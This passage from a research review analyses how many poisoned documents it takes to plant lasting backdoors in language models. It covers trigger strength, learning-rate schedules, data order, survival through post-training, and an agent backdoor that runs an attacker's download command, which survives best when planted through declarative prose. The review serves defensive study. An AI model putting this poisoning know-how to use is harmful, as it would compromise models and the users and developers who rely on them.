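Under the theory, if the trigger stays the same, the number of poisoned examples needed grows in direct proportion to the amount of data, just as it does without feature learning. Souly and colleagues did not use stronger triggers for larger corpora, so the theory fits their results only if the larger models respond about 2.2 times as strongly to the same string. Nobody has measured whether they do. The theory also assumes that training finds the weights that minimise average error over all the data, so it leaves out the order of the updates and any forgetting between them.

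The evidence for the two exponents comes from artificial data and three small image datasets, with poison fractions between 1% and 36%. In the main comparison on images, the training points were random samples from distributions fitted to the images, not the images themselves. Seddik and Seddik did not test a language model, and it isn't obvious what would count as the strength of a trigger made of words.

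A stronger trigger can also work against the attacker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, let the trigger in the training data differ in strength from the one used at test time. A sticker on a road sign can only be so large, for example, while the attacker can edit training images freely. With the test trigger fixed, attack success rose with the strength of the training trigger up to a point and then fell. In a linear model, the learned weight on the trigger direction is roughly

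h = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where α is now the training strength and A, B and C depend on the data and the share of poison. When α is very large, even a small weight is enough to classify the poisoned examples correctly, so the classifier has no reason to learn a larger one. That small weight is then too weak for the modest trigger at test time. The same rise and fall appeared in ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 5% of the data poisoned.

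This limits the trade-off that Seddik and Seddik describe. An attacker can make up for rarer poison with a stronger trigger only if the trigger can be just as strong when used on the trained model. C is proportional to the share of poison, so the peak moves to higher strengths as poison becomes rarer. The reversal should therefore matter less at very low poisoning rates. It may also matter little for text, where an attacker can usually type the exact string they planted.

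Flynn and colleagues also found that the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. Clean examples give the classifier little information about that direction, so they do little to counteract the poison. Seddik and Seddik's formulas imply the same, although their text describes high-variance directions as the more effective ones. In language, the nearest equivalent is probably a phrase that rarely appears in clean text. But in these theories, rarity only makes the trigger more effective. With everything else fixed, the attacker must still poison a constant share of the data as the training set grows.

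## How do learning rate, batches and the order of the data change the number needed?

Training settings can change the number of poisoned examples an attack needs by a factor of four or more, even when the model and the target behaviour stay the same. Lowering the learning rate raises the number, and so does concentrating the poisoned examples in a few updates. Most of the evidence comes from smaller experiments in which Souly and colleagues changed one training condition at a time.

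### Poison packed into fewer batches

In the Pythia language-switching runs, models needed more poisoned passages when these were concentrated in a few batches. Souly and colleagues separately varied the share of poisoned passages in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

At a given density, models needed the same number of poisoned passages whether or not clean batches came between the poisoned ones. Only density changed the number needed, and the paper's introduction describes this effect as minimal.

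Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. At 10% density, a batch of 1,024 passages contains about 102 poisoned ones, so 1,000 of them take about ten steps. At 50% density, they take two. All the passages in a batch act on the same version of the model, so 512 poisoned passages in one batch all respond to the same error. When poisoned passages are spread over several steps, each group can correct the error left by the previous one. The poisoned steps don't have to be consecutive, since clean steps in between didn't weaken the attack.

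The hypothesis is probably only part of the answer. If only the number of steps mattered, dense and sparse batches would have needed the same number of steps, but the dense ones needed slightly fewer. The number of passages in each step therefore also has some effect.

The density of poison within batches should hardly matter when the poison is scattered through a web corpus. If 250 documents fall at random into Pythia's 143,000 steps, there is about an 80% chance that no two share a batch. Souly and colleagues also expect realistic attacks to stay well below the densities at which they saw the effect.

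### The learning rate

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on sets of 1,000 examples and varied the multiplier that OpenAI's service applies to the learning rate. As the multiplier fell from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

Lowering the learning rate 16-fold raised the number of poisoned examples needed 4.5-fold, close to the square root of 16. If the strength of the backdoor were just the sum of the poisoned updates, the lower rate would have required 320 examples. One possible reason for the smaller increase is that a lower rate also weakens the effect of the clean examples, which in this experiment trained the model to answer in English.

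Most developers lower the learning rate as training goes on, which weakens any poison that arrives late. If the rate falls in a straight line from η₀ to zero over T steps, its value at step t is

η(t) = η₀ × (1 − t/T)

When the learning rate falls linearly to zero, an example 90% of the way through a run moves the parameters about a tenth as far as one at the start. For examples spread evenly over the run, the average rate is half the starting rate. Souly and colleagues found that evenly spread poison gave much the same results under a linear schedule as under a constant rate. Poison in the last 2% of the run has far less effect, because the average rate there is only 1% of the starting rate.

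### Poison placed first, last or throughout fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested the order of the data with the backdoor that makes Llama comply with harmful requests. In sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, they put the poisoned examples and their matching refusals at the beginning of fine-tuning, at the end, or evenly throughout.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling to zero |
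|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Most successful | Most successful |
| All at the beginning | "Mostly ineffective" in the captions, but 20 examples "sufficient" in the text | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the end | Effective with about 100 examples, but not with 20 | Ineffective |

The paper is inconsistent about poison placed at the beginning of fine-tuning. According to the text, 20 poisoned examples are enough at the beginning but not at the end, while a figure caption describes poison at the beginning as mostly ineffective. Both could be true if 20 early examples left a weak backdoor and 20 late ones left none. That would fit the text's statement that clean fine-tuning "does not completely remove" a backdoor learned from 20 examples. But the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the claim that 20 early examples are enough is uncertain.

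Spreading the poison may work best because the model needs several gradient steps to learn it. These runs used batches of 32, so 20 poisoned examples and their 20 refusals fall within only two updates when they are placed together. Spread through 10,000 examples, the same 20 poisoned examples would fall into almost 20 different updates. A block with 100 poisoned examples spans six or seven updates, which was enough for the attack to work when the block came at the end of training and the learning rate was constant.

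The concentration of the poison can't explain any advantage of placing it at the beginning of fine-tuning rather than the end, because it is equally concentrated in both cases. Souly and colleagues infer that the clean fine-tuning beforehand made the backdoor harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation for this. In support, they found that poison placed at the end required fewer examples in the 1,000-example set than in the 10,000-example set, so more clean data did raise the number needed when the poison came last.

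Training on clean data after the poison eventually erased its effect. When the poisoned examples came first, ASR fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. At a batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 updates, although the paper gives 32,000. The clean examples were harmless instructions without the trigger, so this is evidence against the idea that such data leave a backdoor intact. Poison spread evenly through sets of 100,000 examples still worked, presumably because later poisoned examples kept restoring the backdoor as clean ones weakened it.

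### Early and late in pretraining

In pretraining, the Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 all learned the language switch after about four fully poisoned batches. Souly and colleagues trained all three at the learning rate from step 142,000, so that only the amount of earlier clean training differed. With their original learning rates, the checkpoints needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches, though results were noisier at step 35,000, where the rate was highest.

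This test is too coarse to detect a change in the requirement from 100 documents to 200, because every batch added 1,024 poisoned passages in a single update, and four batches contained about 4,100. The experiment also measures only how fast the model learned the backdoor. The effect of poison added at step 35,000 would still have to last through another 108,000 steps.

Two further experiments measured how continued clean pretraining affects the backdoor. In one, the researchers trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five fully poisoned batches, then resumed clean training for the roughly 1,000 steps left in the original schedule. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so the decay kept slowing. On such a curve, the rate falls as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The learning rate was at its lowest during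 this period, so clean updates in the middle of a run, when the learning rate is higher, might erase the backdoor faster.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it quickly stopped. Souly and colleagues point out that this favours an attacker who poisons the data early in training, because the backdoor becomes harder to detect.

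The other experiment started from the halfway checkpoint and compared three combinations of batch density and spacing. The researchers began clean training only when ASR was close to 100%, and continued it for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. ASR declined slowly in all three cases, but the pattern of decline differed. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first, yet was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which combination produces the longest-lasting backdoor. Their result shows that two backdoors with the same ASR can differ in persistence.

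In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) separate learning from forgetting more cleanly, using ordinary documents. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, but replaced a small part of the data with thousands of new documents. They compared the result with the original model, which had otherwise trained on the same data in the same order. They also matched each inserted document with a similar one they left out, and measured the effect of one exposure as the model's gain in log-probability per token on the inserted document, minus any gain on the matched one.

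The learning rate fell linearly to zero over this stage, so early documents had a strong effect on the model at first, but most of that effect faded. Late documents had a weaker effect, most of which lasted. Multiplying the peak effect by the share that remained gives almost the same final effect for both.

| When the document appeared | Peak effect | Share surviving to the end | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
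| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The model at the end of training therefore seems, wrongly, to have forgotten nothing. Banaei and colleagues warn that the balance depends on this schedule. If the learning rate stayed high until late in training, late documents would probably leave a stronger trace than early ones. Late insertions did leave a stronger trace in the Hubble runs of Wei and colleagues, where memorization peaked once the model had trained on every inserted copy and then declined.

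The balance may be different for backdoors, because attack success rate (ASR) rises steeply around a threshold, while the log-probability of a document changes gradually. The same modest loss of strength could therefore disable one backdoor but leave another working. Nobody appears to have repeated the OLMo experiment with poisoned documents.

### Larger batches

Large developers use larger batches, averaging each update over far more text than most of these fine-tuning experiments did. The best measurement of batch size's effect comes from *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned three small code-summarization models for ten passes over 10,000 examples. With ten poisoned examples, the average attack success rate (ASR) was above 80% at a batch size of 1 and below 5% at a batch size of 32.

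Wang and colleagues favour dilution within the batch as an explanation. But larger batches also meant fewer updates, about 3,100 instead of 100,000. At a batch size of 32, one of the three models barely learned to summarise, and its score for matching human summaries fell from 18.3 to 2.7. The other two still scored above 17, compared with about 19 normally, so too little training can't fully explain the effect. A developer who increased the batch size would normally raise the learning rate as well, which should offset some of the effect.

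If an update averages over B passages, each passage moves the parameters by an amount proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate. A common rule of thumb is to raise η with the square root of B, which makes η/B fall as 1/√B. By this rough calculation, an attacker would need about four times as many poisoned documents if the batch were 16 times larger. If the developer raised η in proportion to B, the number wouldn't change. This calculation doesn't account for how modern optimisers rescale updates, and no published pretraining experiment has varied batch size with the poison count fixed.

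### Repeated passes and duplicate documents

Training on the same data several times gives each poisoned document several chances to work. Wang and colleagues tested this with five poisoned examples in 10,000. Two of their models showed almost no backdoor during the first three passes but acquired one later. In the third model, with one kind of trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 90% by the fourth pass, then dropped to about 25% by the tenth. The researchers suspect that this model had memorized the five examples whole and no longer responded to the trigger in unfamiliar code.

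Ordinary text shows no such reversal, at least by a simpler measure. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times, and the effect on the papers' log-probability grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. But a backdoor has to work on new prompts, and a model can assign a high probability to a repeated document without learning a rule that applies elsewhere. Sixty poisoned documents repeated four times may therefore be less effective than 240 different ones.

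The learning rate may affect what a model learns from repeated data. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that when the learning rate stayed high for longer, high-quality data could be repeated more times before the model's loss on unseen text rose. It suggests that models fit repeated samples more closely at low learning rates. If so, a model that sees repeated poison near the end of a run, when the learning rate is usually low, might memorize more and learn less of a general response to the trigger, but this is untested.

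Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents before training, should hinder a careless attacker more than a careful one. If someone posts the same page 250 times, the developer may keep only one copy. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues shared little except the trigger, so a filter that looks for copies of whole documents would probably keep nearly all of them. Any such filter affects how many documents an attacker must publish, because, as Graf and colleagues point out, planted text must survive crawling, extraction and quality filtering before it reaches training.

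### High-quality data at the end

Developers who add a midtraining phase often lower the learning rate during it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), for example, describes a final phase of 100 billion higher-quality tokens in which the rate fell to a tenth of its earlier value. Poison in the ordinary web data before such a phase would have to survive all the clean training that follows. The model would forget little of the poison in the high-quality data, but it would train on much of that poison at a low learning rate.

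How much a model learns from data late in training depends on when the learning rate falls. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), more curated data in the last 10% of training improved benchmark scores when the rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered them under a cosine schedule, which reduces the rate gradually throughout training. The developers conjecture that the rate under the cosine schedule was by then too low for the model to adapt. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the lowest loss on late data when the rate stayed high through most of the final phase and fell only near the end.

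Important data may be best placed before the last steps of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested finished 610-million-parameter models on the batches from each point in their training. A low loss on a batch indicates that the model retained it well. Placing high-quality data where this loss was lowest gave the best results under every schedule tested.

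If poisoned documents behave like other data, these improvements would also help an attacker who got documents into the final mixture. The attacker might then need fewer than the 250 documents that worked when scattered through a whole run. However, none of these studies included poison, and curated sources may be harder to infiltrate than the open web. An experiment could test whether poisoned documents behave like other data by placing the same ones in the early web data, in the final phase or throughout, and repeating each run with an early and a late fall in the learning rate.

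## Does a backdoor planted in pretraining survive later training?

Some backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training, depending mainly on the target behaviour and on how the attacker writes the poisoned documents. A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish has survived with roughly as much poisoned text as it takes to plant it. One that makes the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive even when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command has survived reliably only with about 500,000 poisoned documents, though researchers have tested few smaller numbers.

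People almost never use a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor usually has to survive later training to affect them. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in their experiments, but a backdoor that still works in a finished chatbot may need more. They acknowledge that they did not test realistic post-training and so have not shown a complete attack.

### How post-training could raise the number needed

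The simple model of a gibberish backdoor used earlier, in which q is the model's general tendency to write gibberish and r is what the trigger adds, shows how large the difference could be. With the same settings as before (q at −10 and a learning rate of 0.1), the number of poisoned documents needed to reach a given r is

k ≈ (r + e^(r − 10)) / 0.1

The exponential term appears because a model that already writes gibberish after the trigger learns almost nothing from further poisoned documents. Suppose post-training lowers q by making gibberish less likely in general, but does not change r. For the backdoor to work half the time, r must fully offset q by the end of pretraining.

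| q after post-training | r needed | Poisoned documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (unchanged) | 10 | about 110 |
| −12 | 12 | about 190 |
| −15 | 15 | about 1,600 |
| −20 | 20 | about 220,000 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they don't depend on the size of the corpus. In the formula k = c × D^a / N^b, post-training of this kind raises c and leaves a unchanged. The number of documents an attacker needs could therefore stay constant as training sets grow and still be in the thousands or more. Real post-training may also erase part of r, which would raise the number further.

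### The first tests on finished chatbots

Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison pretraining data and then turn the models into chatbots. They post-trained each model on clean data in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, including safe answers to harmful questions. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. They called an attack persistent if it had a measurable effect after both stages, compared with an unpoisoned model.

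With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, three of their four attacks persisted:

- The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts.
- A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. It leaked more text than a handwritten request to an unpoisoned model did, except in the smallest model.
- The attack without a trigger shifted the models towards the attacker's preferred products and false facts.

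The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as the unpoisoned ones.

Under the simple model, the attack may have failed because a pretrained model complies with harmful requests with or without the trigger, so it learns little about the trigger from the poisoned documents. Safety training then lowers the general tendency to comply, and the trigger's r is too small to make up for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern. The models had learned something about the trigger, because it often made them write incoherent text.

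Zhang and colleagues also reduced the poison rate for the gibberish backdoor in tenfold steps. The lowest rate at which the backdoor clearly persisted was 0.001% of tokens, or 1 million tokens in their corpus of 100 billion. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used contain 420,000 tokens, a little less than half as many. A gibberish backdoor that survives into a finished chatbot may therefore not take much more poison than planting one does.

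The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used short fake chats as poison, so the same number of tokens meant more documents. Their largest model also trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter. Nobody appears to have post-trained the models that were poisoned with 250 documents, which would be the direct test.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later replicated two of the four attacks in *Train Once, Answer All*, which combined ten unrelated experiments in a single training run to save computing power. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and planted prompt repetition at a rate of 0.1% and gibberish at 0.01%. Both backdoors worked, but Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the model straight after pretraining, with no safety training, so their result doesn't show whether the backdoors would survive later training. They also trained models with 179 million to 2.7 billion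 parameters, and prompt repetition worked even in the smallest.

### Training that opposes the target behaviour

Souly and colleagues simulated safety training on a small scale against their language-switching backdoor. Since German answers stood in for harmful ones, they wrote "alignment" examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. The examples did not need to contain the trigger.

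They applied the method to two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, one with 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. About 100 alignment examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. They used 2,000 alignment examples on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which they had poisoned in continued pretraining. Its attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first trained it to follow instructions.

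The alignment examples trained the models against the exact behaviour that the backdoor produces. A real developer would rarely have such examples, because someone who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to collect German questions with English answers. Developers do train their models to refuse harmful requests, so the test is a fair comparison for a backdoor that undoes refusals, but a poor one for a backdoor whose target behaviour the developer hasn't thought of.

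An earlier and better-known experiment had the opposite result. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models backdoors that made them insert flaws into code or produce hateful statements. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, these backdoors survived standard post-training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Of the removal methods tested in *Sleeper Agents*, supervised training on good behaviour worked best, and it was more effective on small models.

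The two sets of results differ in too many ways for size alone to explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Few attackers could do that, and it probably creates a much stronger association than a few documents scattered through a web corpus. *Sleeper Agents* shows that post-training can fail to remove a strong backdoor, and that it fails more often in larger models. It doesn't show how much pretraining poison would create a backdoor that strong.

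### An agent that runs an attacker's command

Hu and colleagues followed pretraining poison through a fuller set of later training stages. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that type commands. The poison was meant to make the agents type a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, even long after the model's release.

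They compared two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string that never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page or a support ticket. The second was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might include in a request without any help from the attacker.

The post-training data were clean and came in three stages:

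- Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them about computer commands, and went through them five times.
- DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
- Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks. The model tried each task 16 times, and a program checked the results.

Hu and colleagues mainly report Pass@32, the share of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command. They argue that this suits a deployed agent, which will meet the trigger many times, since the attacker needs only one success. But Pass@32 can make a weak backdoor look strong. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, Pass@32 would be

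1 − 0.99^32 ≈ 27.5%

The table gives Pass@32 beside the single-attempt rate, which is the usual ASR. All figures are averages over three runs at the end of post-training, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. The poison was the more effective of two designs and made up 0.1% of tokens.

| Trigger | Model size | Pass@32 | Single-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
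| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The largest agent ran the attacker's command on about half of all attempts with the ordinary trigger, but on fewer than one in fifty with the rare string.

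The rare-string successes were also concentrated on certain prompts. In the strongest of the three runs at 4 billion parameters, the single-attempt rate was 3.96% and Pass@32 was 20.0%. Four prompts in five never produced the command, and the others produced it on about 6 of their 32 attempts. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, Pass@32 would have been about 73%. An attacker who could identify the vulnerable prompts would succeed much more often than the average rate.

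The ordinary trigger also worked on unfamiliar paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model had a Pass@32 of 92.0% on paths it had never encountered and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents. The backdoors were also hard to notice. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command on at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on general benchmarks were within a point of those of unpoisoned models.

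### A backdoor that appears only after fine-tuning

For most of these models, a test straight after pretraining would have missed the backdoor. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model had a Pass@32 of 0.4% after pretraining and 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning. With the ordinary string, the average over three runs rose from 30.2% to 92.0%, though one run had already reached 85% before fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Clean fine-tuning teaches it to act as an agent, and the poisoned association can then affect what it does.

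Post-training can therefore strengthen a backdoor as well as weaken it. A developer who tests only the pretrained model may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

The later stages made little difference. For the ordinary trigger at 4 billion parameters, Pass@32 was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare string it was 13.8% and 10.5%.

One reason may be that these stages were short. Going by the batch sizes Hu and colleagues list, supervised fine-tuning took about 11,000 updates, while DPO took about 220, at a peak learning rate one fortieth as high. Reinforcement learning used only about 60 batches of tasks. Those tasks also didn't contain the trigger, so the agents would rarely have produced the attacker's command and been penalised for it. Longer reinforcement learning on similar tasks might still leave the backdoor in place, but these experiments don't show whether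 it would.

### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The form of the poisoned documents made more difference than any stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues compared demonstrations with declarations. A demonstration is a fake conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the target behaviour. A declaration states the rule as a fact in ordinary prose.

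For the harmless German backdoor, a demonstration would be a chat in which someone asks a question in English with the trigger phrase and gets an answer in German. A declaration might be an article mentioning that the phrase makes the software answer in German.

| Trigger (4 billion parameters) | Final Pass@32 with declarations | Final Pass@32 with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 92.7% | 3.2% |
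| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted with demonstrations survive post-training less well than those planted with declarations because demonstrations closely resemble the conversations in which the backdoor has to work. A demonstration teaches the model to respond a certain way in a certain kind of conversation, and clean post-training then teaches it to respond differently in the same kind of conversation. A declaration teaches it something closer to a belief about what a situation requires. Post-training shows the model how to use a computer but never contradicts that belief, so the model can still act on it later.

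They connect this with earlier work in which models fine-tuned on synthetic documents asserting a fact then behaved as if it were true. The idea also fits the tests on the other backdoors. Souly and colleagues' imitation safety training directly contradicted the language-switching backdoor and almost removed it, while ordinary chat training did little against the gibberish backdoor.

The evidence doesn't establish this explanation. The models poisoned with demonstrations showed almost no backdoor at any stage, even straight after pretraining, so there may have been nothing for post-training to overwrite. The demonstrations used 32 public conversation formats, none of which matched the finished agent's, and the models may have tied the behaviour to those formats. Format can't be the whole problem, because the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues worked almost perfectly, even though it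 also came from fake chats in formats that differed from the final one. But gibberish is much easier to carry over to a new format than an exact command is. The declarations were also more varied, with 50 writing styles against 20 for the demonstrations. Testing the pretrained models in the formats used in the demonstrations would show whether they had ever learned the backdoor.

With the same number of poisoned tokens, one design produced a working backdoor and the other nearly failed, so a count of the documents an attacker needs means little unless the design is also specified. All the pretraining counts that Souly and colleagues report come from demonstrations of the target behaviour, and it is unknown whether declarations would lower or raise them.

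### What model size adds

Hu and colleagues' main runs test the effect of model size more cleanly than most pretraining studies do, because every model trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text. For the ordinary trigger, all three of the largest models had a higher final Pass@32 than any of the smaller ones. For the rare string, the averages also rise with size, but the ranges overlap, so the trend is less certain.

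Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training. That agrees with *Sleeper Agents* and with the evidence that larger models forget less. But a larger model could also have learned the association better during pretraining, and most of these backdoors can't be measured until fine-tuning brings them out. The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor is stronger in larger finished agents, but not whether the difference arises in pretraining or later.

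In the earlier tests, Zhang and colleagues found a clear size effect only for prompt repetition. Their gibberish backdoor already worked so well in small models that it could hardly work better in larger ones. The researchers also suggest that their models may have trained on too little text to reveal other patterns.

### From half a million documents to 250

The 0.1% poison rate in the main agent experiments amounts to 100 million poisoned tokens. The counts and rates in the smaller runs imply that poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so this is about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish.

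Hu and colleagues also trained models with far fewer documents, using declarations in every run and running each setting once. Each model had its own roughly Chinchilla-optimal corpus. The table shows the final Pass@32, with a dash where there was no run.

| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
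|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Ordinary string | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | Ordinary string | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | Rare string | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | Rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The zeros for 250 documents weaken the constant-count claim less than they seem to, partly because the documents were so short. At 200 tokens each, 250 documents contain 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the poisoned text in the gibberish experiments. The run with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, is closer to those experiments in the amount of poisoned text. Nobody knows whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more, so it is unclear which run is the right comparison.

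With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), and in about 22 of 32,000 attempts. It never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor is probably real in this model, though very weak.

It is much less certain that 2,500 documents would have the same effect in another run. A model of the same size with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. On a second set of tests, with the trigger at a random place in the request, the figures were 1.7% for 2,500 documents and 0.4% for 50,000, so the difference seems to come from the models rather than the choice of test prompts. Even with about 500,000 documents, three runs at this model size ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

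Only the row for 50,000 poisoned documents includes all three model sizes and success high enough to compare. The backdoor reached 20.8% success in the middle model but stayed below 1% in the smallest and largest. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor the poisoning rate explains this pattern alone. The number alone should produce similar results in all three models, and the rate alone should give the smallest model the strongest backdoor, since poison made up 0.07% of its tokens, against 0.025% for the middle model and 0.01% for the largest. The pattern also does not fit the steady rise with size that Hu and colleagues describe for their main runs.

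Chance seems the most likely explanation for the middle model's result. In the main runs, three models of that size trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents, and none had a final Pass@32 above 9.4%. Those models also trained on two and a half times as much clean text, but even if the number of poisoned documents needed grew in proportion to the corpus, they had about four times as many as they would have needed to match the middle model's result.

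These runs therefore can't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for a lasting agent backdoor is constant. No two of them keep the model size and the number of poisoned documents the same while changing the amount of clean text, so they provide no evidence about a, the strength of dilution. They also leave the number itself uncertain. For the ordinary trigger at 1.7 billion parameters, 2,500 documents left no backdoor and about 500,000 left a strong one, but no run tested a number in between. At 4 billion parameters, the gap is from 250 to 500,000.

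A lasting backdoor of this kind probably needs many more than 250 documents. But the results don't show that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the corpus, because the experimenters chose that rate, and the one weak success at 0.0005% suggests that some effect can survive far below it.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at several poison rates in their own large pretraining runs and test them again after each later training stage. This would provide better evidence without a separate training run for every question. The Gaperon developers planted their backdoors at only one poison count, so we can't learn from their models how many poisoned documents it takes for a backdoor to last.

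## Does a more complex trigger or behaviour need more poison?

Harder backdoors need more poison, sometimes ten times as much or more. Difficulty depends on what the model already represents and can do, so a backdoor that looks elaborate to a person may be easy for a model to learn. Even for harder backdoors, the number of poisoned documents needed doesn't seem to grow with the training set. It may grow for false beliefs, because clean text often covers the same subject.

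A backdoor's trigger and target behaviour can each be simple or complex. The trigger may be one rare phrase or a rule that combines several features of the input, and the behaviour may be anything from gibberish to a planned action.

### Triggers that require several strings

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) measured how the number of examples needed grows as the trigger becomes more demanding. The experiments fine-tuned open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give one fixed reply whenever a prompt contained every string in a secret set of one to ten strings. The training sample also included prompts missing some of the strings, paired with ordinary replies.

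Kaneko tried samples of 30 to 10,000 examples, with five random seeds for each size, and counted a backdoor as installed when its balanced accuracy reached 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of triggered prompts that activate the backdoor and the share of other prompts that don't. A model that always gave the fixed reply would score 50%.

Models needed more examples when the trigger required more strings. Other comparisons in the paper imply that a trigger requiring eight strings needed at most about 3,000. Kaneko also trained models to work out the trigger rule, as a defender would. When these models had to get their labels by probing the backdoored model, some runs failed at nine strings and most failed at ten, even with 10,000 examples. Because these runs tested recovery of the rule, they don't show that an attacker would fail to plant it.

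Learning theory gives a reason for the growth. Suppose a learner considers R possible rules and keeps one that fits all its examples. That rule will be wrong on at most a share ε of new inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples reaches

(ln R + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If the attacker picks strings from 100,000 candidates, there are 100,000 possible one-string rules and about 3 × 10^43 ten-string rules. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 290 examples for one string and 2,060 for ten. The number of examples rises only about sevenfold because each example can eliminate many rules at once. Language models don't search through rules this way, so the exact figures don't apply to them. But the formula suggests that a more complex trigger needs more examples, and that the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, since the formula has no term for unrelated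 clean data.

Some of the additional data serves to stop the backdoor from activating on only part of the trigger. If every poisoned example contains both trigger strings and clean data contain neither, a model can fit its training data by responding to just one of them. The backdoor will then work when the attacker uses both strings, but it will also activate on prompts with only one. An attacker who doesn't mind these unintended activations may need hardly more poison for ten strings than for one, and ASR alone wouldn't distinguish the resulting backdoor from one that requires all ten.

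### Rules that are easy to state but hard to learn

In another of Kaneko's experiments, each input contained a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger was a value of at least 512 at one secret position. The four models learned this rule slowly, even though it can be stated in one sentence.

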